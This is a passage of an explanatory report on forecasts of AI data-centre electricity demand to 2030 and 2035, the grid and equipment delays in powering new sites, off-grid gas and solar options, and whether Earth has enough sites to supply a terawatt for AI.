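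Projected demand depends heavily on how many announced projects get built. For example, a region might have 10 GW of data centres operating, 10 GW under construction and 40 GW announced. If nine-tenths of the capacity under construction and a fifth of the announced capacity opened by 2030, the region would have 27 GW. If two-fifths of the announced capacity opened instead, it would have 35 GW. Counting every project in full gives 60 GW. Experience is a poor guide to what fraction will open, because developers have never before announced so many projects of this size.

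This method tends to overestimate capacity in the next few years, since projects fail or run late, and may underestimate it later, since many sites that will open in 2030 are not yet listed. Satellite images help correct the near-term overestimate. The IEA uses them to track 93 large AI sites, whose estimated capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in the two years to September 2026. The sites would reach about 50 GW if developers finished them all.

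### Extending trends

The simplest method is extrapolation, which applies a past growth rate to future years. The difficulty is choosing the rate. Data-centre consumption grew by 12% a year in the five years to 2024, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025), and by 17% in 2025. Gartner expects 26% in 2026. Each row below starts from the IEA's figure of 485 TWh for 2025.

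| Annual growth | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 855 TWh | 1,510 TWh |
| 17% | 1,060 TWh | 2,330 TWh |
| 26% | 1,540 TWh | 4,890 TWh |

Projecting AI-focused data centres separately from the rest also changes the result. Electricity consumption grew by 50% in AI-focused data centres in 2025 and by about 6% in the others. If both rates continued, total consumption in 2030 would be about 1,600 TWh, compared with 1,060 TWh if the total kept growing at 17%. The first figure is higher because the fast-growing part becomes a larger share of the total each year, which raises overall growth. But a growth rate of 50% is less likely to last than one of 17%.

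Extrapolation overestimates electricity demand when growth is about to slow and underestimates it when a new use is about to grow quickly.

### Current forecasts for 2030

Projections of data-centre electricity demand can change substantially within months. Gartner (2025) projected 980 TWh for 2030 and seven months later projected over 1,200 TWh, although its estimate for 2025 had barely changed.

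| Forecast | Published | Scope | Main method | Consumption in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | November 2025 | World | Electricity use by type of server | 980 TWh |
| EPRI | February 2026 | US | Project lists | 390 to 800 TWh (9% to 17% of US electricity) |
| IEA, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* | April 2026 | World | Server shipments and other industry data | 950 TWh |
| Gartner | June 2026 | World | Electricity use by type of server | Over 1,200 TWh |
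| Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | US | Server shipments | 649 TWh, range 521 to 843 (11.8%, range 9.5% to 15.3%) |
| IEA, *World Energy Outlook 2026* | November 2026 | World | Server shipments and satellite images | 1,000 TWh |

The IEA's world forecasts and Berkeley Lab's US forecast do not fit together well. If American data centres used 649 TWh of a world total of 950 TWh, the rest of the world would use about 300 TWh, only 50 TWh more than in 2025. That is hard to believe, given how much China and other countries are building. Replacing the IEA's 2025 forecast for the US with Berkeley Lab's would raise the world total to about 1,160 TWh, close to Gartner's figure. Much of the disagreement about world demand could therefore come from different assumptions about how many AI chips American companies will install.

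These forecasters all attribute most of the growth to AI. Gartner estimates that AI servers will use 258 TWh in 2027, up from 95 TWh in 2025, while conventional servers will use 200 TWh, up from 193 TWh. The forecasters disagree about how soon AI's growth will slow. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their consumption between 2025 and 2030, which is growth of about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. Their average draw in 2030 would be 53 GW, which would require roughly 100 GW of capacity if they run at the capacity factor of today's hyperscale sites. Epoch AI's chip count implies that much capacity by about the end of 2029, even if growth slows sharply. The IEA is therefore forecasting very large growth, but its forecast is cautious by the standards of the AI industry.

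### Why the IEA's figure barely moved

The IEA's first detailed projection, in April 2025, was that data centres would use 945 TWh of electricity in 2030. A year later, the IEA projected 950 TWh. Between the two projections, leading technology companies announced that they would raise their capital spending by 75% in 2026, to $715 billion.

The IEA attributes its stable outlook mainly to shortages. *Powering the Digital Economy* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the agency, cites bottlenecks in the supply of energy and technology, from memory chips to grid connections. When suppliers are already working at full capacity, extra spending produces little more computing, and some of the money goes into higher prices. The IEA concludes that the bottlenecks make its faster scenarios less likely in the next few years. In the fastest of the 2025 scenarios, consumption triples by 2030.

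The original forecast also assumed a boom, with demand growing nearly 15% a year from 2024 to reach 945 TWh. The 17% growth in 2025 was in line with the IEA's projection. The agency's current forecast implies $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030, or $780 billion a year. The $715 billion is slightly less, but the figures are not quite comparable, because the $715 billion covers all spending by a few companies and the forecast covers data centres worldwide. Spending on this scale would have to continue for five years to meet the forecast.

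The growth in data-centre investment may not continue. Data-centre companies' planned spending for 2026 would use almost all the cash that their businesses generate, so they are borrowing more. They issued around $200 billion of debt in 2025. Investors have also become more cautious. The stock-market value of the largest data-centre operators rose by about $2 trillion between March and October 2025, then stopped growing, and smaller companies that rent out AI computing lost almost all their gains. The IEA treats these as mixed signals and does not assume that all planned spending will result in working data centres.

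By November 2026 the IEA had raised its projection by about 5%, to 1,000 TWh. The figure comes from its Stated Policies Scenario, which includes policies that governments have firmly developed even if they are not yet in force (Evans, 2026, *IEA*, Carbon Brief). It is a calculation of what would follow from those policies and the IEA's other assumptions, although people usually quote it as a prediction.

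### How earlier forecasts turned out

The most famous bad forecast appeared in a 1999 *Forbes* article, "Dig more coal: the PCs are coming", in which Peter Huber and Mark Mills projected that half of the US electric grid would be powering the digital economy within a decade. Other versions of the claim give the date as 2020. In 2024 data centres used 4.7% of US electricity, and adding everyone's computers and phones would still leave the total far below half.

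They started from the belief that computers and office equipment already used about 13% of US electricity, but Berkeley Lab researchers who checked put the share at 2% to 3%. Mills had assumed that a personal computer and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, several times the real figure. This is the server-counting method with a wrong number in the fourth step, and rapid growth then multiplied the error.

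US data centres nearly doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2005, and in 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency warned that it could nearly double again by 2011. Instead, consumption was nearly flat in the US and worldwide from 2010 to about 2017. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that global consumption rose by only 6% between 2010 and 2018, while the amount of computing rose more than sixfold.

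Three changes made this possible. Servers became more efficient, especially when idle. Virtualisation, software that lets one machine do the work of several, allowed operators to switch off little-used servers. And companies moved their computing from small server rooms, where cooling could use nearly as much electricity as the computers, to large, efficient data centres.

Forecasters later made the opposite error and underestimated growth. In 2016 Berkeley Lab projected that US data centres would use about 73 TWh in 2020, hardly more than in 2014. But the number of servers grew quickly from about 2017, and AI chips drew far more power than the processors in ordinary servers. Smith and colleagues note that most estimates of US consumption rise from between 60 and 80 TWh around 2017 to between 150 and 200 TWh in 2023. Berkeley Lab estimated in 2024 that the load had tripled in a decade.

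### What each side draws from the record

People who doubt the high forecasts point to 1999 and to the years when demand stayed flat. Chip makers, developers and utilities all benefit when others expect rapid growth, as technology companies did in 1999. Efficiency has also improved more than forecasters expected in the past, and could do so again. In the example above, the inference server averaged 3.2 kW when busy 20% of the time. If better scheduling made it busy 40% of the time, it would average 4.4 kW and do twice the work, so each task would take about 30% less electricity. Virtualisation brought much the same kind of saving in the 2010s.

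People who expect rapid growth reply that operators have already made the easiest savings, most clearly in cooling. If every data centre in the world ran its overheads as efficiently as today's hyperscale sites do, total consumption would fall by about 18%, which is roughly one year's growth. They also point out that recent forecasts have more often been too low than too high. US data-centre power in 2025 exceeded S&P Global's projection from June of that year, and EPRI raised its range for 2030 by 60%.

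The comparison with 1999 is weak because Huber and Mills were wrong about current consumption by a factor of four or more, whereas today's estimates of the world total agree to within perhaps 25%. The years of flat consumption are a better warning, because they show that computing can grow very quickly without using more electricity. But AI's electricity use has kept growing even though the energy used per task has fallen tenfold each year. For consumption to level off soon, efficiency would have to improve even faster, or new uses would have to run out.

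Forecasts up to about 2027 rest largely on chips that customers have already ordered and buildings visible in satellite images. Later forecasts depend mostly on whether investors keep funding data centres. If they do, the projection of 950 TWh in 2030 is probably too low, since it requires growth of only 14% a year, less than in 2025. The projection could easily be too high if investment stops, regardless of how much capacity could physically be built.

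### Forecasts to 2035

Uncertainty grows quickly after 2030. In its 2025 report, the IEA projected about 1,200 TWh for 2035 in its central case. Its other cases ranged from 700 TWh, if companies adopted AI slowly and bottlenecks persisted, to 1,700 TWh, if adoption was fast and supply chains kept up. The agency now thinks consumption after 2030 could be higher than it expected, because suppliers are investing in new factories and users are taking up applications that need more energy.

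AI will also affect electricity use outside data centres. The IEA estimates that if AI speeds up economic growth, world energy demand in 2035 could be 1% to 4% higher than otherwise. But known uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save about 3% of the energy that the world's consumers use, if companies adopted them widely. That is about three times as much energy as data centres use in the central case for 2035. These figures cover all forms of energy, and the savings are not a forecast. The indirect effects of AI could be larger than the electricity use of data centres, but it is unclear whether they would raise or lower demand overall.

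None of these forecasts comes close to a physical limit on the world's electricity. In the IEA's highest case, data centres in 2035 would use about 6% as much electricity as the whole world uses now. If their demand grew by 26% every year from 2025, the figure for 2035 would be about 17%.

The disagreement about 2030 matters more for delay and cost. The gap between 950 and 1,200 TWh equals an average load of 29 GW, or nearly 60 GW of data-centre capacity at current rates of use. Utilities have to decide years in advance whether to build for it. If they plan for the lower figure and the higher one is right, data centres will have to wait for power. If they plan for the higher figure and the boom ends, someone will have to pay for power plants and lines that nobody needs yet.

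## How slow delivery of power delays AI and raises its cost

A data centre takes one to three years to build, but the grid equipment that supplies it may take five to 15, according to Mercer's *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (2026). Developers therefore judge a site largely by its speed to power, the time between choosing it and getting electricity there. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, the wait has reached seven years, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025), from the think tank CSIS. Most of the detailed evidence on these delays comes from the United States.

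### From a site to a working connection

The grid operator first simulates the network at its busiest hours with the new data centre added. If a line or transformer would overload, engineers work out which upgrades would prevent it and what they would cost. If the developer decides to go ahead, a further study determines how to connect the site physically. The utility starts building only after the developer signs an agreement. Power plants join a separate but similar queue, where the median time from request to signature was 34 months for agreements signed in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). Nobody has equally good data for data centres.

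The studies take so long mainly because developers withdraw most of their requests, including 72% of those submitted since 2000. When a project drops out, the upgrades it would have paid for are removed from the plan, and the operator may have to redo the studies of projects later in the queue. One restudy raised a wind farm's upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after the wind farm had started operating. Operators now study requests in groups, which reduces the number of restudies, but the backlog has kept growing.

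If the study shows that a new high-voltage line is needed, the utility has to find a route, get permits for its full length, and then build it, which takes years. In one survey, power-plant developers named transmission construction as the top cause of delay.

Closer to the site, a substation lowers the voltage. It needs transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers, and Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) report in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* that manufacturers often have backlogs of several years for both. Demand exceeds what factories can produce, and the special steel in transformer cores is also scarce. Sims reports in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* that American AI companies still depend on Chinese components because US factories cannot supply enough electrical equipment.

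The grid may also need new power plants, and large gas turbines have the longest waits of any equipment. Newkirk and colleagues give four to seven years, and *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) gives five to seven. Building a large turbine into a working plant then takes another 24 to 30 months, according to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). The blades are the hardest part to make. Manufacturers use single-crystal nickel alloys to withstand the extreme heat, and only four Western firms produce the blades, for jet engines as well as power plants. Turbine makers have also been cautious about expanding because they remember how quickly orders can fall. General Electric shipped over 60 GW of turbines in 2001 and less than 10 GW a year at its low point after 2017. Its successor, GE Vernova, plans to reach 24 GW a year without enlarging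 its factories.

Some of these waits overlap, since a developer can order transformers while the studies are under way. The median power plant waited 55 months for its connection in 2023, up from less than 20 months in 2005.

### What a year of waiting costs

Energy makes up roughly 15% of the lifetime cost of an AI data centre, and chips about 70%. A developer whose chips sit idle for lack of electricity is therefore wasting the more expensive input.

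Epoch AI estimates that a data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year in total, with the price of the chips and buildings spread over their lifetimes. Energy, at 15 percent of that, comes to $1.275 billion. This is probably high, since 1 GW around the clock at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost $0.7 billion. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a company renting out AI computing earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt.

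| Event | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One year's delay, chips already bought | $10–12 billion in lost revenue, less $1.3 billion of energy not used | $8.7–10.7 billion |
| One year's delay, nothing bought yet | $10–12 billion in lost revenue, less $8.5 billion of costs avoided | $1.5–3.5 billion |
| Electricity at double the price for one year | 15% of $8.5 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Electricity at double the price for five years | 5 × $1.275 billion | $6.4 billion |

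CSIS reports that the largest technology companies cannot get enough electricity for the chips they already have. A developer with idle chips would do better to pay double for electricity for five years than to wait one year for the normal price. If a developer can time its purchases so that the chips arrive with the power, a year's delay costs only the lost profit, and paying double to avoid that delay is worthwhile for at most one to three years.

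Companies that sell their own models' answers can lose much more. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate their revenue at up to $100 billion per gigawatt a year in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry. The figure can only apply to chips that serve paying customers nearly all the time, and developers use much of their compute for research. But even at a fifth of that revenue, the price of electricity would be a minor concern.

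By the same numbers, the price of electricity is only a weak limit on AI scaling. Doubling it raises the cost of computing by 15%, which about six months of ordinary progress in chips would offset. A tenfold increase would multiply the cost by 2.35, which is a substantial rise, but developers have been increasing their compute by a larger factor than 2.35 every year.

### Off-grid power compared with waiting for the grid

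Newkirk and colleagues applied this reasoning to the whole continental United States in November 2026. They imagined a training centre with 100,000 H100 chips and a maximum load of about 131 MW, and placed it at each of 4,317 locations. They compared four ways to power it:

- solar panels and batteries, with the alternating current (AC) that ordinary grids use
- solar panels and batteries, with direct current (DC) throughout
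- gas turbines on site, with diesel generators as backup
- a grid connection

For each location, the researchers calculated the hourly load, including the effect of weather on cooling. They searched for the cheapest off-grid designs that would meet the full load in at least 99% of hours. They calculated each system's cost per kilowatt-hour by dividing its lifetime costs by the electricity it delivered, discounting both at 7% a year.

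Grid power is usually cheapest on this measure. It costs 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in Houston, while an all-DC solar system in West Texas would cost 27 cents and the AC version 33 cents. Panels, batteries and chips all use direct current, so an all-DC system needs no inverters, wastes less energy and is 18% cheaper on average than the AC version. The cost of solar power depends less on yearly sunshine than on the longest cloudy spell, because the system has to keep supplying power throughout it. A site in western Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same sunlight over a year, but power would cost 21 cents in Colorado and 61 cents in California. Gas power costs 25 to 30 cents from a plant of 10 to 20 MW and approaches grid prices at the largest plants.

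The ranking changes once the researchers include the value of time. They assume that solar takes two years to build and a gas plant four, and that a grid connection takes from two and a half to five years, depending on the state. Every hour that a chip waits costs $2.40, the market rent for an H100:

speed-adjusted cost = (cost of the power system + value of lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

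A year's wait costs $2.1 billion for a site with 100,000 chips. The site would draw roughly 100 MW on average, so paying 27 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 6 would add less than $0.2 billion a year. Avoiding a one-year wait would cover the extra cost of solar power for more than ten years.

On the speed-adjusted measure, all-DC solar is cheapest in 85% of locations. The grid is cheapest in the other 15%, including Maine, where connections are quick, and Georgia and East Texas, where power is also cheap. If gas plants took three years instead of four, solar would be cheapest in about 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%. At the median location, solar beats the grid if an hour of a chip's time is worth more than $1.61.

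These results depend heavily on the value of lost computing, which is calculated as the full rent for every chip from the first day of construction. A developer who ordered chips to arrive with the power would lose much less. The model also leaves out gas engines, which arrive sooner than large turbines and which developers are buying in large numbers. It assumes that land comes without delay and that all-DC equipment is available at scale, though some of it is not. It also favours the grid by leaving out the cost of the upgrades that a large new load may require. The study gives good reason to think that speed matters more than the price of electricity, but its finding that solar beats gas is much less secure.

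### Gas engines and turbines on site

Most developers who need power quickly have chosen gas. When xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so it installed 422 MW of gas turbines. Ostrovsky notes that the company brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days this way. Other companies followed, and by September 2026 Holbrook and colleagues had counted firm orders for 75 GW of on-site generating equipment for AI, including 20 GW ordered in the second quarter alone. They expected about 3 GW of US computing capacity to be running on such plants by the end of the year, so nearly all of the ordered capacity has yet to come online.

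Small generators come sooner than the turbines that utilities buy. Pandey and colleagues gave these figures at the end of 2025:

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Time to get it | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engines adapted for power | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months | $1,700–2,000 |
| Industrial gas turbines | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months | $1,500–1,800 |
| Piston engines | 3–20 MW | 15–24 months | $1,700–2,000 |
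| Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it | 0.3 MW | Weeks to install, after manufacture | $3,000–4,000 |

Turbines have since sold out through 2030. Buyers have turned to piston engines, which need few exotic alloys and face little demand from utilities. OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 of them to power 1.4 GW of computing.

A power plant for 1 GW of computing costs about $5 billion, roughly a ninth of the cost of the data centre. Raising the money can be difficult because lenders want to see a signed customer, customers want a credible delivery date, and the developer cannot commit to a date without first paying deposits on the equipment.

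Air-quality rules are another obstacle. A gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant in a year usually needs a full federal-standard review, which can add years. Even with good pollution controls, a plant running at 250 MW all year would emit about 241 tons of nitrogen oxides, so a gigawatt site easily exceeds the threshold. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico tried to stay below it by dividing its turbines between two plants. The developer proposed a cap of 248.9 tons for one of them, but the state regulator objected that nobody could enforce a cap so close to the threshold. After more than 7,000 public comments, the developer withdrew the plan in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, but in August the state's Supreme Court paused the new permit proceedings too. The site's gas pipeline was also due that month, but Holbrook and colleagues now expect the first gas in April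 or May 2027.

Installing engines takes electricians, who are also needed to build the data centres next door. The same analysts expect the boom to leave the US 288,000 workers short in 2027. Running without a grid connection is also technically difficult. At xAI's first Memphis site, the power draw jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, and swings like these wear out turbine shafts. The company added large batteries to absorb the swings.

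### Solar with batteries

Solar power needs no pipeline, fuel or combustion air permit, but it has barely been used at this scale. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, and Redwood Materials, a battery recycler, have run a small data centre in Nevada since June 2025 on 12 MW of solar panels and used car batteries. The system was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, with the grid as backup. A gigawatt site would be about a hundred times larger and would need a lot of land.

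Solar sites without a grid connection also have a safety problem, because a short circuit may not trip their circuit breakers. An engine or turbine sends out five to ten times its normal current during a short circuit, which is enough to trip a breaker. Solar panels and batteries feed power through electronics that allow only 1.2 to 2 times the normal current. Heavy spinning machines called synchronous condensers can supply the missing current, at extra cost.

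### Data centres that switch off at peak times

Grid operators plan for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of the system sits idle the rest of the time. CSIS writes that the US has effectively no spare capacity, but this is true only in those peak hours. Norris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that US grids could serve another 76 GW of data centres if these cut their annual consumption by 0.25% at peak times, equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. The 76 GW is more than the roughly 50 GW of AI capacity that EPRI expected the country to have by 2030.

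The lost computing would be negligible on average, but the losses would come when the grid is busiest. A training run can pause and resume, but customers still want answers on the hottest afternoon of the year, when air conditioning drives up demand for power. Spare power plants do not help a site if the local line cannot carry their output. Ostrovsky remarks that data centres would already be cutting their power use at peak times if it were easy. But Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reports that developers have begun to accept flexible arrangements they once considered too unwieldy.

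### One training run at 23 sites

A developer who cannot find 10 GW in one place could look for a few hundred megawatts at each of many sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025) works through an example with 23 sites, next to gas plants in the eastern US that each have 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km ring of fibre-optic cable connects the sites.

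Each site holds a copy of the model and processes part of a batch of training data. The sites then exchange the corrections they have calculated, combine them, and update every copy in the same way before starting the next batch. Whether this works depends on how long the exchange takes:

1. Training uses 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, which makes about 1.8 million updates.
2. To finish in 100 days, each update can take about 4.8 seconds.
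3. To extend the run by no more than 5%, the exchange has to take less than about a quarter of a second.
4. The signal needs 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km. The rest of the time is available for sending the data.
5. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, so each link has to carry six million gigabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable.

Epoch AI estimates that this network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. The training run would perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations, about 100 times as many as training Grok 4 took, and would take at most five days longer than it would at a single site.

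Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, though on a smaller scale. This kind of training relies on dedicated cables. Training over the public internet is much harder because a typical home connection can upload only 60 megabits a second, and Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that internet-based projects will gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

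Splitting a run does not reduce the power it needs. The plant with the most spare capacity in the example, in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could because it runs only when local demand peaks. A data centre relying on it would have to switch off at those times. Every site waits for the others at each update, so one shutdown would hold up the whole run unless the remaining sites took over its share. Developers would also need permits in many states, and future training methods might require more communication than the cables could handle. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to split runs only when they have to.

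### Whether money can solve the problem

CSIS calls electricity the most binding constraint on American computing capacity. Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, and Ostrovsky argues that companies able to pay for chips can probably pay for power too. CSIS cites xAI's gas generators in Memphis as evidence of how badly developers want fast power, while Ostrovsky cites them as evidence that developers can get it.

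But a solution that worked for xAI may not work for every company at once. Some developers now buy other companies' places in the turbine queue. One place sold for 16% above the turbine's fixed price, or 46% above with all costs included. The buyer gets power years earlier, but the sale adds no turbines. High prices ease the shortage only if they lead manufacturers and power companies to build more.

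Power companies have responded slowly to rising demand. PJM, which runs the largest US grid, holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. The July 2026 auction attracted only about 0.5 GW of new supply, although the forecast of peak demand for 2028–29 had risen by about 2 GW. Crosier and colleagues argue that an investor can rationally stop building while demand is still growing. A new plant takes years to build, and the expected data centres may not have appeared by then. Its output also lowers the price that the owner's other plants receive.

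Makers of small generators have responded much faster. Within a year, the number of companies with large orders for off-grid data centres rose from 12 to 22. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level, and INNIO, another engine maker, expects to increase its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW a year by 2030. This supports Epoch AI's position, provided that the engines arrive on time and their operators can get gas and permits.

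### Projects delayed in 2026

Sightline Climate, a research firm, expected power constraints and equipment shortages to delay 30% to 50% of the US data-centre projects due in 2026, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). Of 110 projects due in 2025, 26% were late. Sims reports that developers planned to open at least 16 GW of data-centre capacity in 2026 but had only about 5 GW under construction early in the year, and that a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

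These figures probably overstate the effect of power shortages on AI. Some of the missing projects may never have had a customer or financing, and most delayed projects still open eventually. SemiAnalysis, which tracks sites individually, rejects the claim that half of the 2026 capacity is gone. The largest sites have also kept growing quickly.

A constant rate of delay sets AI capacity back once but leaves its growth rate unchanged. Growth slows only if the delays keep getting worse. Suppose developers plan to double AI capacity from 30 GW to 60 GW in a year, and 40% of the new capacity arrives a year late. They end the year with 48 GW, about four months behind schedule. If they plan to double again, to 120 GW, and the same share is late, they reach 96 GW, which is still about four months behind.

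The delays could get worse. Holbrook and colleagues expect the US grid to run out of spare capacity in 2028, after which large new sites would depend mainly on their own power plants. Opposition to data centres is also growing, partly because other electricity customers share the cost of their expansion. Wholesale electricity prices in PJM's region rose by 76% in the year to early 2026, and the region's market monitor attributes up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. After the US midterm elections in November 2026, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned data-centre capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Many of those projects would never have gone ahead anyway. But developers can't overcome local opposition by bringing their own gas turbines, which neighbours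 may object to even more than the data centre.

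## Whether Earth has enough sites to power AI

Even if developers could get grid connections and turbines without delay, they might eventually run short of places to generate power. A useful test is whether Earth has enough sites to generate a terawatt (TW), or 1,000 GW, for AI. That is about 55 times the average power used by today's AI-focused data centres and a little over a quarter of the world's electricity generation. Elon Musk argued in February 2026 that only space can supply AI with power on that scale, in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Elon Musk*.

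### What makes a power site

A power site needs an energy source, land, permits and either a power line to carry the electricity elsewhere or a fibre-optic cable to serve a data centre on the site. A data centre also needs cooling, which takes the most electricity in hot, humid places. Musk says cooling on the hottest days in Memphis adds 40% to a site's power needs, and spare generators for maintenance add another 20% to 25%.

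Maps of empty land overstate the supply of power sites because a site also needs a fibre-optic connection, an owner willing to sell and official approval. Suppose a region has 1,000 km² of flat, sunny land, enough for solar farms that average about 13 GW. If half of that land is within reach of a fibre-optic cable, half of the land within reach is for sale, and officials approve projects on 40% of the land for sale, the region can supply about 1.3 GW. But developers can raise these fractions by laying cable, offering more for the land or sharing revenue with the local government. The supply of sites therefore depends on how much developers will pay and how long they will wait.

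Some places already have most of what a data centre needs. In *To Boldly Go*, a SemiAnalysis report, Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026) expect converted cryptocurrency mines to supply 8 GW by 2028, because the mines have grid connections, approved substations and sometimes usable cooling. Closed factories can offer similar advantages. But 8 GW is less than 1% of a terawatt, so most of the sites needed to reach a terawatt would have to be new.

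### The land for a terawatt of solar power

In a blog post about the interview, Patel estimates that generating an average of 1 TW from solar power would take about 30,000 square miles (78,000 km²) of panels, roughly the area of South Carolina and 1% of the United States. The estimate assumes a capacity factor of 25%, which means installing 4 TW of panels.

Other estimates are similar. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that 100 GW of solar-powered data centres would need 5,000 to 10,000 km² of land. At that rate, a terawatt would need 50,000 to 100,000 km². A reader who commented on Patel's post allowed 45 square miles per gigawatt, or 117,000 km² for a terawatt, which is still less than 0.1% of the world's land.

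Supplying a steady terawatt from off-grid solar sites without gas would also take 80 TWh of batteries, enough to hold about 22 hours of the world's electricity generation. This follows from Forethought's assumption that such a site needs 80 kilowatt-hours of batteries for each kilowatt it supplies around the clock. The panels and batteries would cost about $20 trillion. With gas turbines for cloudy spells and only 12 hours of storage, the cost would fall to $5.6 trillion. Either system would cost less than the data centres, which would cost about $45 trillion at the IEA's prices.

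Estimates of technical potential also suggest that there is more than enough suitable land to generate a terawatt. Technical potential is the electricity that existing technology could generate on suitable land, regardless of cost, access to power lines or permission to build. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory made such estimates for the United States in 2012.

| Source | Technical potential in the US | Average power |
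|---|---|---|
| Large solar farms | 283,000 TWh a year | 32 TW |
| Wind on land | 33,000 TWh a year | 3.7 TW |
| Wind at sea | 17,000 TWh a year | 1.9 TW |

American solar farms could in principle generate nearly nine times as much electricity as the world does now, and American onshore wind farms could roughly match current world output. Supplying a terawatt would take about 3% of that solar potential.

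Nuclear power needs little land, so fuel is the more relevant limit. A reactor that supplies 1 GW uses about 200 tonnes of natural uranium a year, so a thousand of them, supplying 1 TW, would use 200,000 tonnes a year. Known deposits hold about 8 million tonnes, which would last 40 years if no other reactors used any. Higher prices would probably lead miners to find more, and some reactor designs get far more energy from each tonne. Building a thousand large reactors would be harder than fueling them.

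### Musk's argument for space

Musk's argument has six premises.

1. The output of chips is growing exponentially, while the output of electricity outside China is nearly flat.
2. Utilities are too slow to close the gap. A study of a new grid connection alone takes a year.
3. Developers cannot generate enough power themselves, because turbine makers depend on a few companies that can cast the blades.
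4. Solar power on Earth cannot grow fast enough either. US tariffs on imported panels are several hundred percent, domestic factories make few panels, and permits for huge solar farms are hard to get.
5. A solar panel in the right orbit produces about five times as much energy as one on the ground, and it needs no batteries.
6. Rockets will soon make it cheap to reach orbit.

Musk concluded that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within 36 months, or by early 2029. He also predicted that within five years SpaceX would launch more AI computing every year than the total then operating on Earth. He has a large financial interest in this because he runs SpaceX. According to Nishball and colleagues, he could receive up to 302 million of its shares for meeting a target for computing in space.

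The first premise is exaggerated. In 2025 the world's average electricity use grew by about 95 GW, five times what AI-focused data centres use. China accounts for a large part of that growth, so Musk is closer to the truth about the United States. Supply is not fixed there either, and Nishball and colleagues expect far more new generating capacity in the next few years.

The second and third premises describe real delays, but manufacturers are already expanding production of smaller engines. The fourth is mostly about policy. Musk said that using solar power for xAI's Colossus data centre would have been much easier without the tariffs. He also said that Tesla and SpaceX were working towards making 100 GW of solar cells a year. If installed on Earth, one year's output would supply about 25 GW on average, more than all AI-focused data centres use today.

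The fifth premise is about right. Forethought estimates that a panel in orbit produces three to five times as much energy as one at a good site on Earth. The panel has to be in a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night and keeps the satellite almost always in sunlight. The sixth premise is the most uncertain, and the cost of orbital computing depends on it.

Musk also argues that, in the long term, a civilisation that wanted even a millionth of the Sun's output would have to collect it in space, because Earth intercepts only about half a billionth. He put a millionth of the Sun's output at roughly 100,000 times the world's present electricity generation. The correct figure is about 100 million times, which strengthens his argument. However, the argument concerns a very distant future and has little bearing on whether Earth can supply one terawatt or ten.

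### Whether chips or power will run out first

Patel replies that Earth would run short of chips long before it ran short of places for solar panels. Chip factories are the most complicated manufacturing plants ever built, while solar panels are simple to make by comparison. He finds it hard to imagine a world that can make terawatts of advanced chips but can't cover Nevada with panels, or go to the United Arab Emirates if US regulators object. He estimates that a terawatt would take a little over a quarter of Nevada.

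The industry's production figures support him. Nishball and colleagues estimate that 1 GW of AI computing takes 354,000 wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. Building a terawatt in a year would take 354 million wafers, or 21 times the annual output of TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips. Musk hopes that Terafab, a chip factory he plans to build, will eventually process a million wafers a month. At that rate, the factory could supply about 34 GW a year and would need nearly 30 years to supply a terawatt.

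Nishball and colleagues also think chips are already scarcer than power. They estimate that data-centre capacity outside China could grow from 89 GW in 2026 to as much as 338 GW in 2030, with tens of gigawatts to spare in the next few years because factories can't make enough chips to fill it. CSIS, however, considers electricity the most binding constraint on American computing. Both could be right about different companies, since a developer with plenty of chips can still lack power where it wants to build.

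Patel's reply does not address Musk's main objection to covering Nevada with solar panels, which was the difficulty of getting permits. Panels are easier to make than chips, but a country that became very good at making chips could still refuse to approve the solar farms. Nishball and colleagues also expect the chip shortage to ease somewhat between 2032 and 2034, when new factories reach full production. Power could then become the tighter constraint again.

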